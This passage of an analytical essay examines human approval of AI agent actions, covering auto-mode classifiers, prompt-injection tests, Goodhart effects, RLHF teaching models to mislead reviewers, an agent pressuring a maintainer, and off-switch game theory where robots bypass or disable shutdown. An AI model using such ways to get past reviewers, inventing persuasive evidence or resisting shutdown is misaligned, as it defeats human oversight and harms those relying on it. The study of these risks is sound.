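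A sandbox confines the agent to files and connections where it can do little damage, which reduces prompts without requiring the user or a model to judge each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts. Like automatic train protection, a sandbox enforces a limit that somebody set beforehand. It works only if that limit is right, and it is hard to use for jobs that need access to the network or other parts of the computer.

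### Leaving routine approval to a classifier

Auto mode is for work outside those limits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching files need no approval, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do real harm go to the classifier. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. Its second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first one blocked.

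The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't use explanations to talk the classifier into approving a command, though it could persuade a person who reads its account of why the command is safe.

In Anthropic's tests, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

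Anthropic later hired outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result.

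Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to download a malicious tool before running the project's tests. The download command looks like ordinary preparation. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, as the sandbox does.

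Other companies are moving in Anthropic's direction. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions soon begin to do it poorly, according to the technology news site The Next Web. He offers no measurements, only an analogy to nurses who stop responding to false alarms. Amazon's alternative is to set fixed limits on what each agent can do and keep records that link every agent to a responsible person. However, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. The two policies are compatible because an engineer who reviews a finished change can see how its parts fit together, unlike someone approving one command at a time.

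### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different lesson from approval fatigue, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge had made a similar argument about process plants, where operators lose their skills and their mental picture of the plant. An AI agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so the person overseeing it falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that a plan accurately describes what the agent will do or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

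Mitchell and colleagues add that the design of AI agents makes the problem worse, because the user must pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, through an interface organised around the agent's activity. The next section discusses their warning about training on users' approvals.

The evidence is stronger for the loss of attention than for the loss of skill. The decline among Anthropic's testers and the admissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey both fit a loss of attention. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' own accounts and on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A drop from 17% to 5% within one session can't be due to lost skill, though months of delegating programming could plausibly make someone worse at reviewing code.

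The proposed remedies would change both the software and the job. The software could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions for users to judge together. At high-stakes moments, it could ask users what assumption their approval rests on. Employers could rotate reviewers, give them breaks, have them regularly work without AI, and drop output targets that penalize careful checking. A company could also separate the reviewer from whoever benefits when the agent's work goes through, which a developer working alone can't do.

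A strong objection is that users may remove a check that makes them write down an opinion first, since Anthropic's figures on settings show that they removed one that took a few seconds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. An employer can lock the settings, but this slows work, and workers may respond as the lathe operators did when a safeguard got in the way of their task.

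Mitchell and colleagues' argument can also be used against Anthropic's auto mode. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so a user who has to step in has more to catch up on. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. The user therefore takes over in the sessions that have proved difficult, and does so with less recent practice.

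Yan's experiment shows how this handover can fail. In one group, a model reviewed the assistant's actions first and passed doubtful ones to the participant. It passed on all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants approved them 46% of the time. The prompts gave the same plain description as in the other groups. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the task required.

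Asking people to set limits in advance did not solve the problem either. Another group wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and later approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of excessive actions, the lowest share of the three groups. The categories were broad, and a developer who knows a project well might write better rules. Still, setting limits in advance helps only if people are willing to commit to them.

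The two camps disagree less about automation than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgement, and limits that save people's attention for those that do. The camps mainly disagree about whether a model can recognise which actions need judgement, and whether people who no longer handle routine cases will still be able to handle the rest.

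### When one model replaces many reviewers

A person may know things that the classifier can't see, for example that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of a colleague's data. The person also knows what they meant by an ambiguous request, while the classifier has to infer it from their messages. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from getting this inference wrong. These advantages disappear if the person clicks without reading, but a developer who checks every action carefully loses them by switching to auto mode, and Anthropic calls the change arguably a regression for such people.

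Replacing many people with one model also makes failures more alike. If a harmful command gets past the classifier in one session, a similar command is likely to get past it in others. People's decisions vary more. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier had missed. If 57 users each independently had a 5% chance of refusing the same command, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would stop it. That refusal would not protect the other users unless somebody reported the problem, but it would give the company a warning that the classifier might never produce.

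Users can do little to check the replacement. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offer little transparency or control. Claude Code partly addresses this by letting users add their own rules for what the classifier must block. Some of the engineers in Vorwerck's article use such controls to keep particular decisions for themselves. One at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, lets auto mode handle nearly all of his work but has configured it not to approve messages to other people.

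## Search: can a capable optimizer get past any approval rule?

Habit can weaken an approval rule without anybody trying to weaken it. An optimizer that tries many requests and keeps the ones that work puts further pressure on the same reviewer. From this, a sceptic can argue that no approval rule holds against a capable enough optimizer. The argument has five premises:

- the rule can observe only a signal, not the judgement behind it;
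- the signal can occur without the judgement;
- the optimizer gains when this happens;
- the optimizer can find a way to make it happen;
- nobody else notices in time.

If all five premises are true of a system, harmful requests will eventually get through. But the argument depends on every premise, so a designer can answer it by making one false and keeping it false. The premise about what the rule observes holds under any design, while the other four depend, to different degrees, on how people set up the rule, the system and everything around them.

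### Asking for a better signal

One objection to the claim that a rule detects only a signal is that some signals are hard to give without thinking. The finance manager might have to type the supplier's account number from the original contract instead of clicking, which would at least make the manager open the contract. But the manager could copy the number without thinking, as Bainbridge's plant operators did with their instrument readings.

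A company can also plant known errors among the requests. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Canaries measure how well someone reviews in general, but not whether they thought about a particular real request. The premise therefore still holds, although a better signal gives stronger evidence of judgement.

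The drivers at Purley who cancelled warnings by reflex show that people can give the signal without exercising judgement. It is harder to establish whether this happens often enough for an optimizer to rely on it. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial did well beside an AI, and users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, so approval without judgement isn't inevitable. How often it happens depends on three things that designers and employers can change: how many requests people get, what the requests show them and whether they bear the consequences of a mistake.

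### Ten attempts at one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of bad requests and an optimizer can keep submitting them. If it makes ten independent attempts, the probability that the reviewer stops all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 65%. For a catch rate c and n attempts, that probability is 1 − cⁿ.

| Catch rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
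|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A reviewer who makes a tenth as many mistakes can withstand about ten times as many attempts. Few people can become that much more careful, so a program, which can easily make ten times as many attempts, has the advantage.

If the first refusal ends the series, the optimizer succeeds only if its first attempt gets through, so the probability stays at 10% however many attempts it had in reserve. If the series ends after three refusals, the probability is 27%. However, reviewers also refuse sound requests, and ending a series early blocks corrected versions that deserve another look. Somebody must also recognise that two requests belong to the same series, which is hard if the second has a different amount, date and description.

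Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence sometimes helps the reviewer. A manager who has just refused a payment to an unfamiliar account will probably look harder at the next request for the same supplier. If each refusal halves the chance of missing the next attempt, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is 19%. Repeating an identical request may achieve nothing, because a reviewer who refused it for a good reason still has that reason.

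Other kinds of dependence help the optimizer. Each refusal can reveal what the reviewer objects to, so the optimizer can improve its next attempt. Reviewers may also become more lenient with time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more likely to approve. The reviewers' comments pointed to declining effort more than to warranted trust. If a catch rate starts at 90% and falls by five points with each attempt, the probability that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 98%.

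A catch rate of 90% can also be an average across people who differ widely. Suppose nine out of ten managers catch every bad request and the tenth catches none. If an optimizer is assigned one manager at random, its chance of success is 10% however many times it tries. If it can choose whom to ask, it can try each manager in turn and succeed within ten attempts. Dependence between attempts therefore favours the reviewer when the attempts are similar and go to one alert person, but it favours the optimizer when the optimizer can vary them or spread them over time and across people.

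### Choosing the proposal most likely to pass

An optimizer may be able to avoid refusals by drafting many proposals, predicting which one the reviewer is most likely to approve, and submitting only that one. The log then shows one request and one approval.

Suppose that 80% of an agent's drafts are sound, and the reviewer would approve these 90% of the time. Another 15% have an obvious flaw, and the reviewer would approve these 30% of the time. The remaining 5% have a flaw in the reviewer's blind spot, and the reviewer would approve these 97% of the time because they look slightly better than the sound drafts, perhaps because they skip a slow safety check and so would produce a result sooner. The agent knows these probabilities and submits the draft most likely to be approved.

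| Drafts to choose from | Submitted proposals that are harmful | Proposals approved | Proposals both harmful and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 81% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 89% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 93% | 39% |
| 50 | 92% | 96% | 90% |

Choosing between two drafts improves the proposals because it removes most of the obvious flaws. If any draft has the hidden flaw, the agent submits it, and the chance of this is 40% with ten drafts and 92% with 50. The reviewer is as careful as before, and the approval rate has risen, which would look like an improvement to anyone who tracked only that rate.

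The result depends on drafts with the hidden flaw looking better than sound ones. If the reviewer approved drafts with the flaw 89% of the time instead of 97%, the blind spot would be nearly as large, but the agent would submit such a draft only when it had no sound one, which almost never happens with ten to choose from.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this for best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N answers and returns the one scored highest by a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Let g be 1 if an answer has an unwanted feature and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of possible answers that score no higher than that answer. Selection changes the frequency of the feature by N times the covariance of g and U^(N−1). When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring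 answers, so selection makes the feature more frequent if it is more common among those answers than among answers in general.

The experiments focused on sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. Reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the behaviour of the selected or trained models shifted accordingly in every configuration tested. However, selection can amplify only what the drafts contain. If one draft in 2,000 had the hidden flaw in the example above, instead of one in 20, choosing from 50 drafts would produce a harmful proposal only about 2.5% of the time.

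The example also assumes that the agent can tell what will persuade the reviewer. Current models are at least good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than conversations with randomly chosen laypeople did. Shifting an opinion is different from obtaining approval for a particular act, though. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is closer to the reviewer's task, because its participants were paid for correctly judging whether an AI's answers were right. They accepted more of the answers when they also saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

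### Goodhart's law

The example illustrates Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people start using it to control something. Here the pattern is that approved requests have mostly been sound. A company may have years of records that confirm this, but they come from a time when nothing was selecting requests for their chance of approval.

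Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which such a relationship fails. All of them can affect the finance manager:

- **Regressional:** the manager's impressions contain some random error, so the requests that impress most owe part of their appeal to luck.
- **Extremal:** the manager learned to judge ordinary invoices, and a request chosen from thousands of drafts may be unlike any of them.
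- **Causal:** sound requests used to have more paperwork, so the company orders the agent to attach paperwork to everything, and the paperwork stops telling sound requests from bad ones.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with goals of its own learns what the manager checks and prepares its requests to match.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable for any inexact measure. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which credits earlier work on the "optimizer's curse", shows how large it can be even with a single candidate. If a change does one unit of harm and the test's random error has a standard deviation of one unit, the test shows a benefit only about 16% of the time. When it does, it overstates the change's value by 1.53 units on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a unit. A company that adopts whatever passes the test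 will be disappointed, even if nobody has tried to mislead it.

Some errors in a checker are more useful to an optimizer than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which determine whether a request may go ahead. They could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so they could score each explanation's true quality even when they used a flawed checker to reward the model. One checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to add irrelevant facts, in one case citing eight when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true quality score instead raised true quality to 0.87.

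Random errors only slowed the model's learning, and errors that left good explanations ranked above bad ones did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure by auditing the checker before training, though the amount of damage varied between set-ups. Their checkers were mostly simple programs, so the result applies to human reviewers only by analogy. If it does apply, a reviewer who makes many scattered mistakes may be safer than one who makes few but reliably prefers a certain kind of bad proposal, and nobody could distinguish the two by catch rate alone.

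### What an agent tries after a refusal

If the reviewer refuses, or the company bans a practice after an incident, the AI may switch to a close substitute. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, describes how this can happen. An AI judges some option X to be best, and its developers add a penalty P meant to rule out X and everything like it. The AI may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored highly by the AI's own measure, so similar behaviours are likely to score highly too.

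In the entry's main example, developers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it from giving them heroin. The AI may well find another drug or trick with much the same effect. Companies sometimes do this when the law bans a profitable practice, switching to one that barely complies. The agent that split a 14,000 dollar payment in two is a mild case of the same behavior.

According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the problem is likely when the AI searches for means to a goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, and the developers can't state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, banning the centre square leaves no close substitute, and anyone can confirm this by checking all nine squares. Chess is far too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of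 a good result.

These conditions also suggest the best reply to the claim that an optimizer can always find a way past a rule, which is that a designer can shrink the space it searches. The company can list permitted acts instead of forbidden ones, as the entry also recommends. For example, the agent might be able to pay only already verified suppliers, to accounts the company has already checked, up to the amount on a matching order. Two payments of 7,000 dollars would then gain the agent nothing, because their total could not exceed the order. Automatic train protection works for a similar reason.

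Unlike a fixed ban, a human reviewer can also refuse X′ even if nobody foresaw it, as long as the request reaches the reviewer and shows what is wrong. The problem of the nearest unblocked strategy therefore applies most directly to the boundary of the rule, which determines what needs approval. It applies to the reviewer only to the extent that the agent can learn a pattern in the reviewer's refusals. A list of permitted acts has a drawback too, because everything unusual then needs approval, and many harmless unusual requests can habituate the reviewer again.

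### When approvals become training data

Search does damage only if the optimizer gains from approvals it shouldn't have received. This premise depends on design more than the others do, because developers choose what to reward. But approvals are easy to collect and look like a measure of success, so developers are tempted to reward them. The next section discusses systems that have a reason to prefer the person's real decision.

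Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could create a feedback loop. An alert user studies an agent's plan and sometimes withholds approval, while a tired one approves anything that reads well. If the developer counts both users' approvals as successes, training makes the agent more likely to produce whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. These give the next user less reason to think carefully, so later approvals carry even less information.

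Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not observed it from start to finish. The best-known early evidence for its central step comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a reward model rating the answers in place of people. Wen and colleagues applied it to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Then 35 people checked answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students checked programs, with ten minutes for each.

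After training, people judged the models' work correct 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the work was barely more correct. People accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before training and 65% to 70% after. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The reviewers put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on answers and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

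Those models are now very old, and the time limits were short. Wen and colleagues also ran a comparison that favours the defenders of approval rules. When they rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models improved, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The trouble came from rewarding a stand-in for people's approval, not from training itself.

Newer studies have found the same pattern in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved an AI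 juror towards conviction. When the juror initially doubted the defendant's guilt, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The trained model used false information more often when the juror was harder to convince. Nearly all of its trials contained false information when the juror started out doubtful, compared with 73% when the juror started out neutral. This counts against the idea that stricter reviewers are enough, at least where the system learns from their decisions. However, the juror was an AI and could not punish the model for making things up. Logical arguments also persuaded the juror, so the model could have won honestly, but its reward did not distinguish between honest arguments and invented facts. Telling the model which strategies were acceptable and penalizing the others reduced the inventions but made the model somewhat less persuasive.

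Other results limit how far the loop can run. In Arunkumar and colleagues' study, one checker tested only whether the model stated the right decision. Nearly every answer passed, and 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing, because the method learns from differences between scores. If the same holds for people, a user who approves everything can't teach an agent to manipulate anyone, so the loop requires reviewers who still refuse some requests, but for the wrong reasons.

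People may also like flattery only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same assistant, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. In separate tests with repeated pushback on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version with no special instructions 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, which supports the sceptic. But they rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. Training on these ratings would make a model less like the accurate version, but would do little to make it more flattering than the ordinary one.

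Developers can also strengthen the reviewer during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only judge. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to get the judge to approve wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts stayed informative. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without the critic and 77% for a model trained on the true answers, and it no longer collapsed afterwards.

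The critic then became an optimizer itself. Without a length limit, it won almost every dispute by writing more, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A 150-word limit prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead used labels to indicate to the model how strict its evaluator was. With labels for a strict evaluator, the model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% under ordinary training. The gain was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs still produced a sycophantic model.

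### Whether anybody notices in time

The sceptic's remaining premise is that nobody outside the approval step notices the failure before it does harm. The most persuasive objection is that approval is rarely the only check, because colleagues, customers and auditors also see what a system does. A well-known case from 2025 supports both the premise and the objection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released an update on 25 April that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. According to the company, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

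The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user trials raised an alarm, and that the company released the update because test results were good, although some experts had expressed concern about the chatbot's style. Three days is quick for a chatbot, whose makers can restore an older version, but it would be too slow for a payment that leaves the country in seconds. The fault was also crude and reached a huge number of people at once, whereas a slight change in how one company's agent words its payment requests might never attract attention. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled in the same way as other human reviewers.

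Catching a problem in time depends on who else checks, what they can see, and whether they can still reverse the act. For example, a company can hold payments for a day, have a second person compare them with the contracts, and keep that person's judgments out of the agent's training.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 test, run with some safety filters disabled, in which an AI agent pressed a real software maintainer to approve a harmful change. The maintainer refused. Sceptics of approval rules can argue that the case shows an agent can come to treat a human approver as an obstacle without being told to, while defenders can reply that a person's judgement stopped a capable system at the point where the rule required it. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended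 on human vigilance. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. One refusal can't establish how often maintainers would refuse, and an agent that fails with one maintainer can try another.

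## Deference: when a system has reason to keep the human decision

The agent in AISI's test stood to gain by getting past the maintainer. But if an AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, and it is unsure what that is, it has its own reason to ask, since the user's refusal would save it from a mistake. This is the strongest theoretical case that a human-involvement rule can hold, because a more capable optimizer would only be better at seeing why it should keep the person's decision.

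### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an act that is worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
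- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the act and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

Both players receive the same payoff, since the robot's goal is to benefit the human.

If the robot decides alone, it should act when E[U], the average of U over its beliefs, is positive, and switch itself off otherwise. Deciding alone is therefore worth max(E[U], 0). If the robot waits, a human who decides correctly allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because the human picks the better outcome in each case, while the robot has to make one choice for all cases. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

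Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking a perfect judge first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the judge stops every bad act. A robot that disabled its off switch would lose half of that value.

### What a careless judge does to the incentive

Real judges make mistakes. If the judge blocks good acts at rate e and approves bad ones at the same rate, the robot gets 10 from a good act with probability 0.8(1 − e) and loses 20 on a bad one with probability 0.2e. Asking is then worth 8 − 12e, which falls below 4, the value of acting without asking, once e exceeds one third. The table compares several judges.

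| Judge | Good acts approved | Bad acts approved | Value of asking | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong one time in ten | 90% | 10% | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Wrong one time in three | 67% | 33% | 4 | 0 |
| Approves all good acts and most bad ones | 100% | 86.4% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 4 | 0 |

Of Anthropic's testers, 86.4% approved the dangerous command, leaving a catch rate of 13.6%. If waiting for an answer reduces the value of the outcome by 1, a tenth of what a good act is worth, the robot should still ask the perfect judge but has no reason to ask one with this catch rate. Even without a delay, the gain from asking disappears if the judge also refuses 6.8% of the good acts. In this example, asking helps only if the judge stops bad acts at more than twice the rate of good ones.

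Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person whose answer has nothing to do with U. The robot then never does better by waiting than by making its own best choice. This is nominal participation, in which the person would have given the same signal whatever the system proposed. People usually object to rubber-stamping because it lets errors through, but in the game it also weakens a well-intentioned system's own reason to keep asking. A company therefore can't count on an AI's deference to make up for an inattentive reviewer.

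When the judge is careless, the robot should sometimes switch itself off rather than act alone. If good and bad acts are equally likely, acting is worth −5 and asking the judge who approves 86.4% of bad acts is worth about −3.6, so the robot should drop the proposal and switch itself off. Bypassing a person is also sometimes acceptable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

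The incentive to ask also shrinks as the system gets better. If only one act in 500 is bad, acting alone is worth 9.94 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.98, so asking is worse if the delay reduces the value by more than 0.04. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant called Rob can either book a hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob misheard more than about one answer in 80, it would do better to book without asking.

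Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in their model that making the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to ask the human, but also makes it less useful. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more possible actions to choose from.

### A system with the wrong idea of what people want

The theorem requires the possibilities the robot considers to include the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when they don't. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does. It is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot counts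 the −50 outcome as +54.

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises. It also ignores an instruction to shut down, because it calculates that shutting down is worse. This does harm in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases together. The robot is still unsure what the human wants and learns from the human's advice, but the error is in a part of its model that it treats as fixed.

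Carey argues for a shutdown command that works whatever the robot has concluded about human preferences. With this command, the human can expect a gain of 0.9 from the same game. The command resembles an interlock because safety depends on one small part that engineers can check, rather than on everything the robot believes. Like an interlock, it can also be bypassed. In another version of the game, the faulty robot takes a route on which the command isn't available, which is avoidance in the sense used earlier.

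Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have earned by continuing, the robot will avoid the command for even a tiny benefit.

### A system that no longer needs to ask

A system might also learn so much about people that it gains no new information from their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a debate about this between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the AI safety group MIRI, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Yudkowsky argues that instead of letting people switch it off, an uncertain AI would do better to stay on, learn all it can about what they want, and then act on its conclusions. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

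Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same gap. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide.

In the earlier example, suppose the robot can predict with 99% accuracy whether an act is good. Acting on its own predictions is worth 8 − 12 × 0.01 = 7.88, so asking a perfect judge adds only 0.12. This small gain is no cause for concern if the predictions are that accurate. But a robot with Carey's error would be just as confident, and further observation would not correct the error.

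Russell replied that an AI can become certain of a badly wrong goal only if its designers gave the right one a probability of zero, which they should never do. While it is still uncertain, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if its final estimate of human preferences were wrong by only 0.1%, people would probably still be far better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when it expects to learn nothing more that is useful, which can happen long before it is certain. He also doubted that anyone can yet write a learning rule that ends up close to what people value.

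Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. Carey's example suggests an ordinary bug could cause this. Russell's reply is persuasive for a system whose designers got the foundations right, but people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about.

Neth also questions whether an AI would always value learning. The theorem assumes a robot that maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Designers might have good reasons to build such a cautious robot, but the theorem would then not guarantee that it defers.

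### When the system sees something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code to do it. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The table shows what running the code is worth.

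| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. So the assistant sometimes bypasses the user even though both want the same thing and the user reasons perfectly.

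Someone reading a one-line permission prompt is in a similar position, since they know what they want but often can't tell what the command will do. The natural remedy is to tell them more. If the assistant in the example could report which kind of code it has, the user would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and asking every time would again be best. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed never loses anything by leaving the decision to a rational person.

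Giving the user more information, but not all of it, can make an assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asked when the user could see only the first digit of the version number. When the user could see the whole number, it asked less often, because the two could get a better result by dividing the decisions differently. Letting the assistant send the user slightly more information can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

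*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay by Freedman and Gleave, extends the game to many rounds. A robot told to shut down in the first of 100 rounds may stay on, because it could still find something useful to do in the other 99. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", removes this problem, since "shut down" then means that nothing else is worth trying. Another problem is that asking before every small act would take more of the human's attention than it is worth, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

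Freedman and Gleave also offer a partial defence of deference. The robots in their examples mostly fail by pausing or waiting for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the act the human has just refused. For the finance manager, an agent that ignores "shut down" but doesn't make the refused payment is much less dangerous than one that makes it. This defence holds only if the agent has understood the refusal, so it doesn't apply to Carey's faulty robot.

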